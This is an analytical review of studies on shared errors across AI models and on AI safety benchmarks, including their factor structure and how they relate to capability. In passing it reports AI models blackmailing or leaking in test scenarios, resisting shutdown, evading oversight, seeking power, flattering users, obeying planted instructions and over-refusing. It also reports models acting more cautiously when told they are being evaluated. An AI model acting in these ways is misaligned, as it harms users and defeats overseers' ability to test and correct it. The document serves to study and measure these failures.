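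Land and Bikel found wrong answer keys by looking at which models matched them. Stronger models are more likely to match the key on a sound question, but less likely to when the key is wrong. For each question, the researchers fitted one curve in which the chance of matching the key rises towards 100% with ability and another in which it falls towards zero, then compared the fits. Among the 200 questions that most favoured the falling curve, 95% of those with a clear best answer had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 judged most of these keys and might share the other models' mistakes, but the researchers also reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand.

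They then inspected the 27 questions that every text-generating model had failed. In 22 cases the answer key was wrong, and in the other five the choice was a matter of taste, so none was a genuine shared mistake. Most of these questions asked models to choose the better of two responses, and the key often marked a one-sentence answer as better than a complete one. In one case, it marked a summary of how to make escargot as better than an actual recipe. Questions that experts have written and checked should have fewer wrong keys, but this result is still a strong reason to check the key before concluding that all models share a blind spot.

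Wrong keys can also explain why accurate models appear to share more errors. Imagine a test with two options per question, on which 5% of the keys are wrong and models' real errors are completely independent. Two models with a real error rate of 5% will be marked wrong on 9.5% of questions each, and on 4.75% together, mostly because of the bad keys. Their errors correlate at

(0.0475 − 0.095²) / (0.095 × 0.905) = 0.45

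For two models with a real error rate of 30%, the same calculation gives 0.03 because the models' own errors outnumber the bad keys.

These invented figures resemble the RewardBench results for judges. Land and Bikel flagged about 4% of the questions they analysed in the original RewardBench and 10% in its successor, so wrong answer keys probably explain some of the 0.42 correlation between frontier judges. The exams in the leaderboard studies also contain wrong keys. For example, MMLU-Pro, which Goel and colleagues used, has a question about how far a falling object travels along a curved path. The key is 198.7 metres, but the correct answer is 209.1, so two models that worked it out correctly would be counted as making the same mistake.

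But wrong answers in the key can't explain all of the agreement. To raise it from 0.13 to 0.42 by themselves, they would have to affect about a third of the questions that a typical pair of models both failed, which is hard to believe for the many weak models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On its main data set, the errors of different models correlated at about 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

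The best candidates for real shared mistakes come from expert-written science questions. Land and Bikel flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond. On those six, weak models guessed, while strong models converged on the same plausible option instead of the keyed answer. Two experts had independently agreed with each key, so the strong models may well have been wrong, but the researchers point out that answers alone can't settle this. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) similarly reports that four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 GPQA questions, and to none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case, all four set up a problem about a rotating object in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, where the key has 3,536. Another case was hardly a mistake, because the models gave the same quantity as the key in different units.

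### Tempting options, shared text and copying

People who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of the models that fail, and the other two split the rest. Two failing models that choose independently will then pick the same wrong option 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). That is close to the 0.60 on HELM, though the calculation assumes no link between the models beyond the wording of the questions.

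*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement among models, which chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average when they got a question wrong. The paper describes these errors as shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option. However, an attractive wrong option is different from a shared misconception. If the option also misleads law students, the error reveals little about AI models in particular, but if it misleads only models, that suggests they learned the same mistake.

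Models can also make mistakes on the same questions because they received the same bad evidence. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama judged how real-world questions had turned out. Their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the documents they had retrieved were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, a problem that using a model from another developer would not fix.

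Shared training text is a plausible cause of shared mistakes because all large developers train on much of the same public internet. If a false claim is common online, many models may learn it. Shared text would also explain why having the same developer has so little effect on agreement between models. But the same pattern would appear if tempting wrong options caused most of the agreement.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can copy that model's errors along with its skills. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, although neither company had announced a connection. Plausible wrong options are very unlikely to explain such close agreement on roughly 3,000 questions. The two models probably have a common origin, or one was trained on the other's outputs. This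 pair is an extreme case, though, and doesn't show how much copying contributes to the average agreement between models.

None of these studies tested a suspected cause of shared errors by training models with and without it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two quite different kinds of AI judge. It lists several possible reasons, including overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and similar training, but concludes that its data are insufficient to distinguish between them.

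### Forecasts of the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved forecasting questions. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

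That conclusion does not follow from the correlation, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters say 50% every time, both have an error of −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though neither forecaster favored yes or no on any question.

Skilled forecasters' errors also correlate, even when their information comes from separate sources. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters have separate sources that are each right 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% when their source points to yes and 20% when it points to no. Each has an average squared error of 0.16, the same as Claude's on Spiro's questions. Their average error is −0.32 when the event happens and +0.32 when it doesn't, so the covariance of their errors is 0.32², or about 0.10. Dividing this by the variance of 0.16 gives a correlation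 of 0.64. A fair baseline for the 0.77 is probably closer to 0.64 than to zero.

For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from other research. People answering the same yes-or-no questions would share the outcomes too. A better test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the invented example, both correlations would be zero.

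The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They may have learned this bias from people. Before ChatGPT's release, the models' biases across subjects such as economics and health correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters, although the comparison covers only five subjects.

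### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models may resemble one another even when no answer is right or wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When describing a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

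Randomly paired answers are a poor baseline because most pairs respond to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Similarity scores at the lower end of the range between models are therefore about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

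Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in the original study, so some excess similarity remains. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it shows that models repeat themselves and is not evidence that different developers' models give similar answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time 50 times, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in the answers they obtained from the original study. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures exaggerate how similar models are in general. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers we can't tell whether the models are any less original than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried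 to collect human answers, but suspected that an AI model had written most of them.

### Votes and AI judges

Shared errors make combining models' answers less useful, whatever causes the errors. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. On another 14.1%, at least one model gave the right answer but was outvoted by models that gave the same wrong answer.

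AI judges can also approve mistakes that they would make themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

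Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. The agreement between models may have been partly justified, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But if models from different developers rated a suitable applicant too low for the same reason, applying to a firm that used another developer's model would not have improved that applicant's chances.

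## Whether safety failures share a factor

The shared mistakes discussed so far were mostly wrong answers to questions of fact or reasoning. A model can also fail by doing something its developer does not want, such as explaining how to make a weapon, agreeing with a user who is wrong, or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. If these failures share a factor, a model prone to one of them will tend to be prone to the others. If that factor is also the capability factor, models should become safer just by becoming more capable.

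### Ability and tendency

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. Evaluators use many safety tests to measure a tendency, or propensity, which is what a model does when it could do otherwise. The two are hard to separate because causing harm usually takes both. Suppose an agent attempts a share *t* of the harmful tasks it receives and completes a share *s* of those it attempts:

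harm rate = *t* × *s*

A weak model that attempts 80% of the tasks and completes 25% of its attempts has the same harm rate, 20%, as a strong model that attempts 25% and completes 80% of those. If the weak model's developer raised its completion rate to 80% without changing how often it attempts the tasks, its harm rate would rise to 64%.

Some tests report only a single result that combines safety with capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, note that AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. They found a similar problem in InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted in the data they read. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, produced only 116 valid outputs in 300 trials and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 74% if the invalid outputs counted as safe and 12% if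 they counted as failures.

Training can also change a model's safety and its abilities separately. A developer can teach a model to refuse questions about poisons without removing what it knows about them, which is why Claude's refusals on the weapons-knowledge test WMDP looked like ignorance. Other kinds of safe behaviour require ability. For example, even an honest model can't correct a misconception that it shares.

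### Safety tests that measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how much safety benchmarks measure capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. Each model's capability score was its score on the first component, which explained 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, with the safety scores oriented so that higher always meant safer.

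| Safety benchmark | What a safe model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral questions correctly | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| BBQ, where the text gives the answer | Answers correctly despite a stereotype | +0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotyped sentences | +0.29 |
| BBQ, where nobody could know the answer | Does not guess from a stereotype | −0.37 |
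| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA track capability about as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. If all the correlations were equal, the first component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%, of the variance, and each benchmark would correlate with the capability score at √0.70, or 0.84.

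Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of tendencies often don't. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark, because small details can change the result. For example, the two versions of BBQ cover the same stereotypes, but their correlations with capability have opposite signs.

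The choice of metric can matter just as much. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and is right half the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.09 versus 0.25) only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

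A safety test could correlate highly with capability even if it also measures something else, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. A low correlation doesn't show that a safety test is good, since a test scored by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero. The models in this study are also old, with Llama 3 and Mixtral among the strongest.

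### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Ren and colleagues compared each safety test with capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared safety tests with one another to find out whether they share a factor of their own. They gave eight benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total, to up to 192 models. For each benchmark, they used two-parameter item response theory (IRT) to estimate each model's "ability", meaning how well it does by that benchmark's own standard. The factor analysis covered the 134 models with complete results.

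A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance but fitted the data badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.32, and researchers usually want a value below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77%. The three-factor model had a good comparative fit index of 0.97, but its RMSEA was still too high.

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single factor to the individual questions, HarmBench loaded on it at +0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. This was not a general factor of safety, because every test would have to load positively on such a factor. The average correlation among the eight benchmarks was only 0.10, compared with about 0.8 for the capability benchmarks that Zhu and Krakauer studied.

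| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Who or what scores the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
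| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text-similarity program | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that could be harmful in context | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. Its correlation with contextual harm was 0.65, so models that refused more on the refusal strictness tests usually did better on AdvBench and Health-ORSC too.

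The evidence that one factor is not enough is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of factors. Parallel analysis gave three factors when it was matched to the factor method, but two when it was based on principal components. In the analysis of individual questions, adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fit. A third dimension added less than half as much improvement as the second, and a fourth added about a third as much as the third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm result, but use three factors because three describe the data better.

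The scoring methods also give reason to doubt the third factor. All four refusal-strictness benchmarks use an AI judge, and none of the others does. Only the two contextual-harm benchmarks are scored by searching for set phrases. This search may miss the way some models phrase their refusals, which would lower those models' scores on both benchmarks and make the scores correlate. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format can matter more than a shared subject, so some of what the factor names suggest is an effect of subject may be an effect of format. Do-Not-Answer also fits the names poorly, because it consists of harmful requests but falls under truthfulness.

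The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones has better support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Desai and colleagues found a weaker trade-off in different models, and also found that safety tests with the same label agreed only weakly. A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, so some models are better than others at both refusing and answering.

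### What an average hides

A single safety score can reward a model for refusing everything. If an evaluator averages three tests of refusing harmful requests and one test of answering harmless ones, a model that refuses every request scores 75%.

| Model | Three refusal tests | Over-refusal test | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones | 70, 70, 70 | 85 | 73.75 |

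The model that refuses everything scores higher, though nobody could use it. If the evaluator first averaged the three refusal tests and then gave refusal and over-refusal equal weight, that model would score 50 and the other would score 77.5. The model that refuses everything scores higher whenever the refusal tests have more than 74% of the weight, and here they have 75%. The evaluator may never have chosen that weight, because it depends on how many similar tests are in the set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make the same objection to unweighted averages and recommend reporting distinct abilities separately.

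The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18. Reversing the score on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, would raise the average to +0.78. But the combined score would then measure strictness, and a model would gain points for refusing harmless requests.

Saturated tests cause a different problem by shrinking the gaps between models' average scores. Stewart and colleagues examined the four datasets in Stanford's HELM Safety suite that might measure harmful refusal and found that three were saturated. If two models both score 99% on three tests and differ by 20 points on the fourth, their averages differ by only five points.

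### Agents that are safe on one test and unsafe on another

Results from safety tests for agents are even less consistent with each other. Wang and colleagues ran several of these tests on models released in 2024 and 2025, and 18 models had results on three of them. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge score is the share of safe records that the model correctly labeled safe.

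| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst on R-Judge, where it called nearly every record unsafe. Some of its AgentHarm score may reflect failed attempts at harmful tasks, although Mistral-Nemo, a similarly weak model, scored only 0.35. The disagreement between the tests is unlikely to come from the random choice of questions, because when Wang and colleagues split each test's questions in half, both halves ranked the models in nearly the same order.

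Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off among the first seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among all 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction. Parallel analysis of the ranks on the three safety tests and two knowledge tests retained no factor. Wang and colleagues consider 18 models too few to determine the factor structure, so a common factor may still exist.

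R-Judge's official score also rewards blanket caution. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

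Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found similarly little agreement between benchmarks' rankings of newer models. They compared AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo (another test of planted instructions) and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results.

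That is lower than unrelated rankings would give. With *m* tests, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests is

average correlation = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

If four tests are unrelated, their average correlation is 0 and *W* is 0.25. A *W* of 0.10 implies an average correlation of about −0.2, which could easily arise by chance with 11 models. InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to the ranking, because its attacks never succeeded against ten of the 11 models.

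The disagreement is clearer in individual models. Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo, where attacks on it succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm, yet every AgentDojo attack on them succeeded. Li and colleagues interpret this as real vulnerability because the models ranked in much the same order across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces (correlations of 0.76 to 0.92). But all the workplaces used the same testing software, and a fault in it could also have produced that agreement. A 100% success rate against leading models from three developers is surprising enough to need a separate check.

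### Where a single factor does appear

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses the others. Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests translated from English into nine other languages. The requests cover 18 kinds of harm, including theft, weapons and discrimination. They collected ten responses to each version from each of 61 model configurations, 1.9 million in all. The largest eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, and they required a ratio of at least 3 to treat the data as one-dimensional.

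There could still be several factors across safety tests, because MultiJail measures only whether models refuse requests they should refuse, and the same AI judge scores every answer. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, five harm benchmarks correlate at 0.57 on average, so one component would explain at least (1 + 4 × 0.57) / 5, or 66%, of their variance. Adding over-refusal and truthfulness lowers the average correlation to 0.10. Analysts who include only harmful requests should therefore expect a dominant factor that reflects refusal rather than safety.

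Wang and colleagues found a similar link between two tests of whether models help with harmful requests. After controlling for scores on the two knowledge tests, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the 19 models came from only eight developers.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence for one factor is also weaker than their sample of 61 configurations suggests. The configurations come from 16 base models by five developers, each run at up to four settings that change how random its answers are. Configurations of the same model had almost identical safety estimates (an intraclass correlation of 0.997), so the sample is equivalent to only about 16 separate models. Sixteen of the configurations were versions of Grok, which gave unsafe answers 5 to 28% of the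 time, compared with 2 to 12% for the rest. A gap like that between one family and the others can by itself produce much of a dominant factor. On a second set of requests, XSafety, the ratio of the eigenvalues was only 3.3, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline.

Although one factor was dominant, the models were least safe in different languages. All the Grok and DeepSeek configurations were most likely to give unsafe answers in English, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

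Results from a broader set of behaviours are harder to reconcile with separate factors. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation, accepting correction and sabotage. In one kind of scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims expert credentials, and the model has to stick to its criticism. The behaviours correlated at 0.54 on average, the first component explained 60% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only that component. Only self-preservation had a negative loading, and at −0.11 it is indistinguishable from zero with 24 models.

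Three features of the study probably make this factor look stronger than it is. None of its six categories is over-refusal, the behaviour that most clearly conflicts with refusal in other data. One AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged all 37 behaviours, so its overall impression of a model's answers could have affected every score. Its scores correlated well with human raters' scores (0.84), but it seldom picked the same faults as they did to justify a low score.

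The factor also correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index among the 19 models that had both scores. If capability affects the behaviours only through this factor, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36. The first component might then explain roughly 40% of the remaining variance, which would still be a substantial common factor. Petrova and Burden suggest the factor could be a real trait or a result of developers training for many kinds of good behaviour at once. The same uncertainty applies to the capability factor.

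Fourteen of the 24 models, including the three with the highest overall scores, scored lower on resisting adversarial attacks than in any other category.

### Whether more capable models are safer

Whether safety failures share a factor depends on the type of failure. More capable models do better when safe behaviour depends mainly on knowing or recognising something, as with the moral questions and misconceptions that Ren and colleagues studied. The pattern is similar on R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise danger. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with its score on the MMLU exam.

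The evidence on tendencies is mixed, and the estimates depend on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues measured two tendencies in 21 models and then added newer models. One test used fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or leak information, and the other used jailbreaks.

| Safe behaviour | Correlation with capability, first 21 models | After adding newer models | 95% interval after adding them |
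|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.54 to +0.22 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.03 to +0.60 |

More capable models may be somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks. Capability has no clear relation to blackmail or leaks, although the more capable models among the first 21 seemed more dangerous, which may have been chance. The capability measure was an average of two knowledge exams, so it could miss skills that matter more for agents.

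Other researchers have found more capable models behaving worse. Sycophancy increased with capability in the 2024 models that Ren and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues cite the AgentMisalignment benchmark, in which more capable agents were on average more inclined to avoid oversight, resist shutdown or seek power. They also warn that weak agents can look safe only because they are incompetent.

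A model's developer may matter more for safety than its capability does. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability and compared seven developers, each with at least three models. The developer accounted for about 57% of the remaining differences in resistance to jailbreaks and 34% of those in avoiding blackmail and leaks. Capability accounts for about 12% of the differences in jailbreak resistance (a correlation of 0.34). On avoiding blackmail and leaks, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19, although the three have similar capability scores.

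The relation between capability and safety differed between developers. On the blackmail and leak scenarios, more capable models tended to be safer at Anthropic (a correlation of 0.71 among five models) and OpenAI (0.59 among eight). Among Mistral's four models, the more capable a model was, the less safe it was, but with so few models, a perfect ordering in one direction or the other happens by chance one time in twelve.

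## When one evaluation suite can serve several developers

If developers' models fail in different ways, an evaluation suite that works well for one company's models may mislead evaluators about another's. Anyone who wants to use one suite for every company has to decide how much to carry over to a new developer's models. They could reuse only the questions, or they could also keep the conclusion, drawn from models already tested, that any model that passes is safe.

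### What can carry over

| What the evaluator carries over | What has to be true of the new developer's models |
|---|---|
| The questions | The models understand the task, and the scoring program can read their answers |
| The estimated difficulty of each question | The questions are as hard for these models as they were for earlier ones |
| The ranking of models | Better models get higher scores, even if all the scores are somewhat too high or too low |
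| The pass mark | The scores themselves are accurate, not just their order |
| The conclusion that a model is safe | The suite covers the ways these models fail, and they behave in use as they did in the test |

Suppose a regulator allows models to fail at most 5% of a suite's requests. An evaluator uses other developers' results to predict that a new model will fail 2%, but it fails 6%. If the other models fail 1%, 8% and 12%, the new model has the second-lowest failure rate on both the predicted and the actual figure. The prediction therefore ranks the model correctly but is wrong about whether it meets the limit.

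Each row of the table usually requires more than the one above it, but model rankings can stay the same even when question difficulties change. Dhar and colleagues found that many questions became easier or harder when the language changed, while the rankings stayed much the same. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a total score. A change that makes every model look slightly safer also leaves the ranking intact, but it lets some models reach the pass mark when they should have failed.

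Short tests are prone to this kind of shared error. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, worked out how far models' average score on a random selection of questions will differ from their average on the whole benchmark. The standard deviation of that error is

shared error = *c*σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*), where *c* = √((*N* − *k*) / (*k*(*N* − 1)))

Here *k* is the number of questions selected from *N*, and *M* is the number of models. σ is the standard deviation of a model's results on single questions, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results.

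If 50 models each fail 5% of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of each model's per-question results (σ) is 0.22. With a correlation of 0.4 between models and a selection of 100 questions, the shared error is about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' results were unrelated, it would be 0.3 points. Testing more models would hardly reduce the shared error, because an unusually easy selection lowers the measured failure rate of nearly all of them at once. The ranking of the models might still be almost perfect.

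Whether passing a test shows that a model is safe also depends on whether the model behaves normally during the test. To simulate a model that doesn't, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system instruction to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, this check caught over 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious on only some questions, but 35% of those in which it was extra cautious throughout. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the runs with extra caution throughout. A model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

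The check for improbable answers also assumes that the same questions are hard for different developers' models. If different questions are hard for a new developer's models, the check could wrongly flag a model for cheating.

### Reasons for and against a shared suite

The main argument for a shared suite is that it makes results comparable. If one company reports a 3% failure rate on its own tests and another reports 5% on different ones, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests. A shared suite also lets evaluators check every company's models for a failure found in one of them.

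A shared suite can also save work. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running modern safety suites in full takes on the order of 100,000 responses. If many models take the same tests, evaluators can spread the work of writing questions, checking answer keys and estimating difficulties across them.

One argument against sharing a suite is that it gives every developer the same blind spots. The usual way of shortening a test makes this worse, because analysts drop questions on which all models get the same result. Suppose every existing model safely refuses a certain request, but a new developer's models comply with it. The request wouldn't distinguish between the existing models, so the shortened test would leave it out and miss the new failure.

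Developers can also train to a test that everybody uses. *MaxxBench* checks for this by slightly changing the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison on 89 tasks and reports that models' scores dropped sharply on the changed versions. It also reports that some base models, which have not yet been tuned to act as assistants, can reproduce whole benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt.

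Scores on a shared suite are less comparable if some developers' models have seen more of the test than others'. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, cites a finding that several model families did up to 13% worse on a private remake of a public arithmetic test. To guard against this problem, it divides its 1,670 questions into a public part, a hidden part and a reserve of 672 that can replace the hidden part if it leaks. Thirteen models scored almost the same on the public and hidden parts, so a new model that did much better on the public part would probably have trained on it.

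A shared suite may also miss failures specific to one developer's models. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT models often do worst in Swahili or Javanese, so an English-only suite would make them look safer than they are.

### Short and adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each question according to how the model answered the earlier ones. It uses difficulties and discriminations that evaluators have already estimated from other models' results with item response theory (IRT). The information a question gives about a model's ability is

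information = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

where *a* is the question's discrimination and *p* is the model's estimated chance of success. A question with discrimination 1.5 gives 0.56 units if the model has an even chance, but only 0.11 if it is 95% likely to succeed. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Ten questions of the first kind therefore give a standard error of 0.42, and ten of the second kind give 0.97. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative question left.

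Hofmann and colleagues tested this method, which they call Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models at many points during their training. They used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that was meant to measure the same capability. With ten questions chosen adaptively, the prediction was off by 10 places on average, compared with 20 for ten random questions. With 500 questions, the average errors were close, at 8.3 and 9.1 places. The adaptive method also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per hundred MMLU questions compared with 0.75 for random selection.

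Hofmann and colleagues excluded relatives of the six models when they estimated question difficulties, so their results provide some evidence about unfamiliar models. But all six were base models, most with about 7 billion parameters. The method also needs regular updating, because it assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier model got right and so could not distinguish among those questions when testing a stronger model.

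Krumdick and colleagues also used an adaptive test to reach their seven-point error on unseen tasks after 16 answers, and even 128 answers only brought the error below six points. By favouring questions that need little text, they reached the seven-point level with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Such a test can roughly estimate how good a model is at many things using few tokens, but it would not be useful for enforcing a 5% limit, because its typical error is larger than the limit.

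Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks and tested whether the short test it chose ranked ten held-out models in the same order as the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 questions were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91. On four of the other benchmarks, the method needed between 4% and 20% of the questions to reach 0.90. On SafetyBench, it had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 questions, although about 560 random questions were enough. On HarmBench, random questions did as well as chosen ones.

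Six questions can be enough to rank models but not to establish that a model is safe. If a model passed six randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The ranking may also matter little to a regulator. On one of the six benchmarks, 67 of the 77 models behaved safely more than 95% of the time, so those 67 would meet a 5% limit on unsafe behavior whatever their rank.

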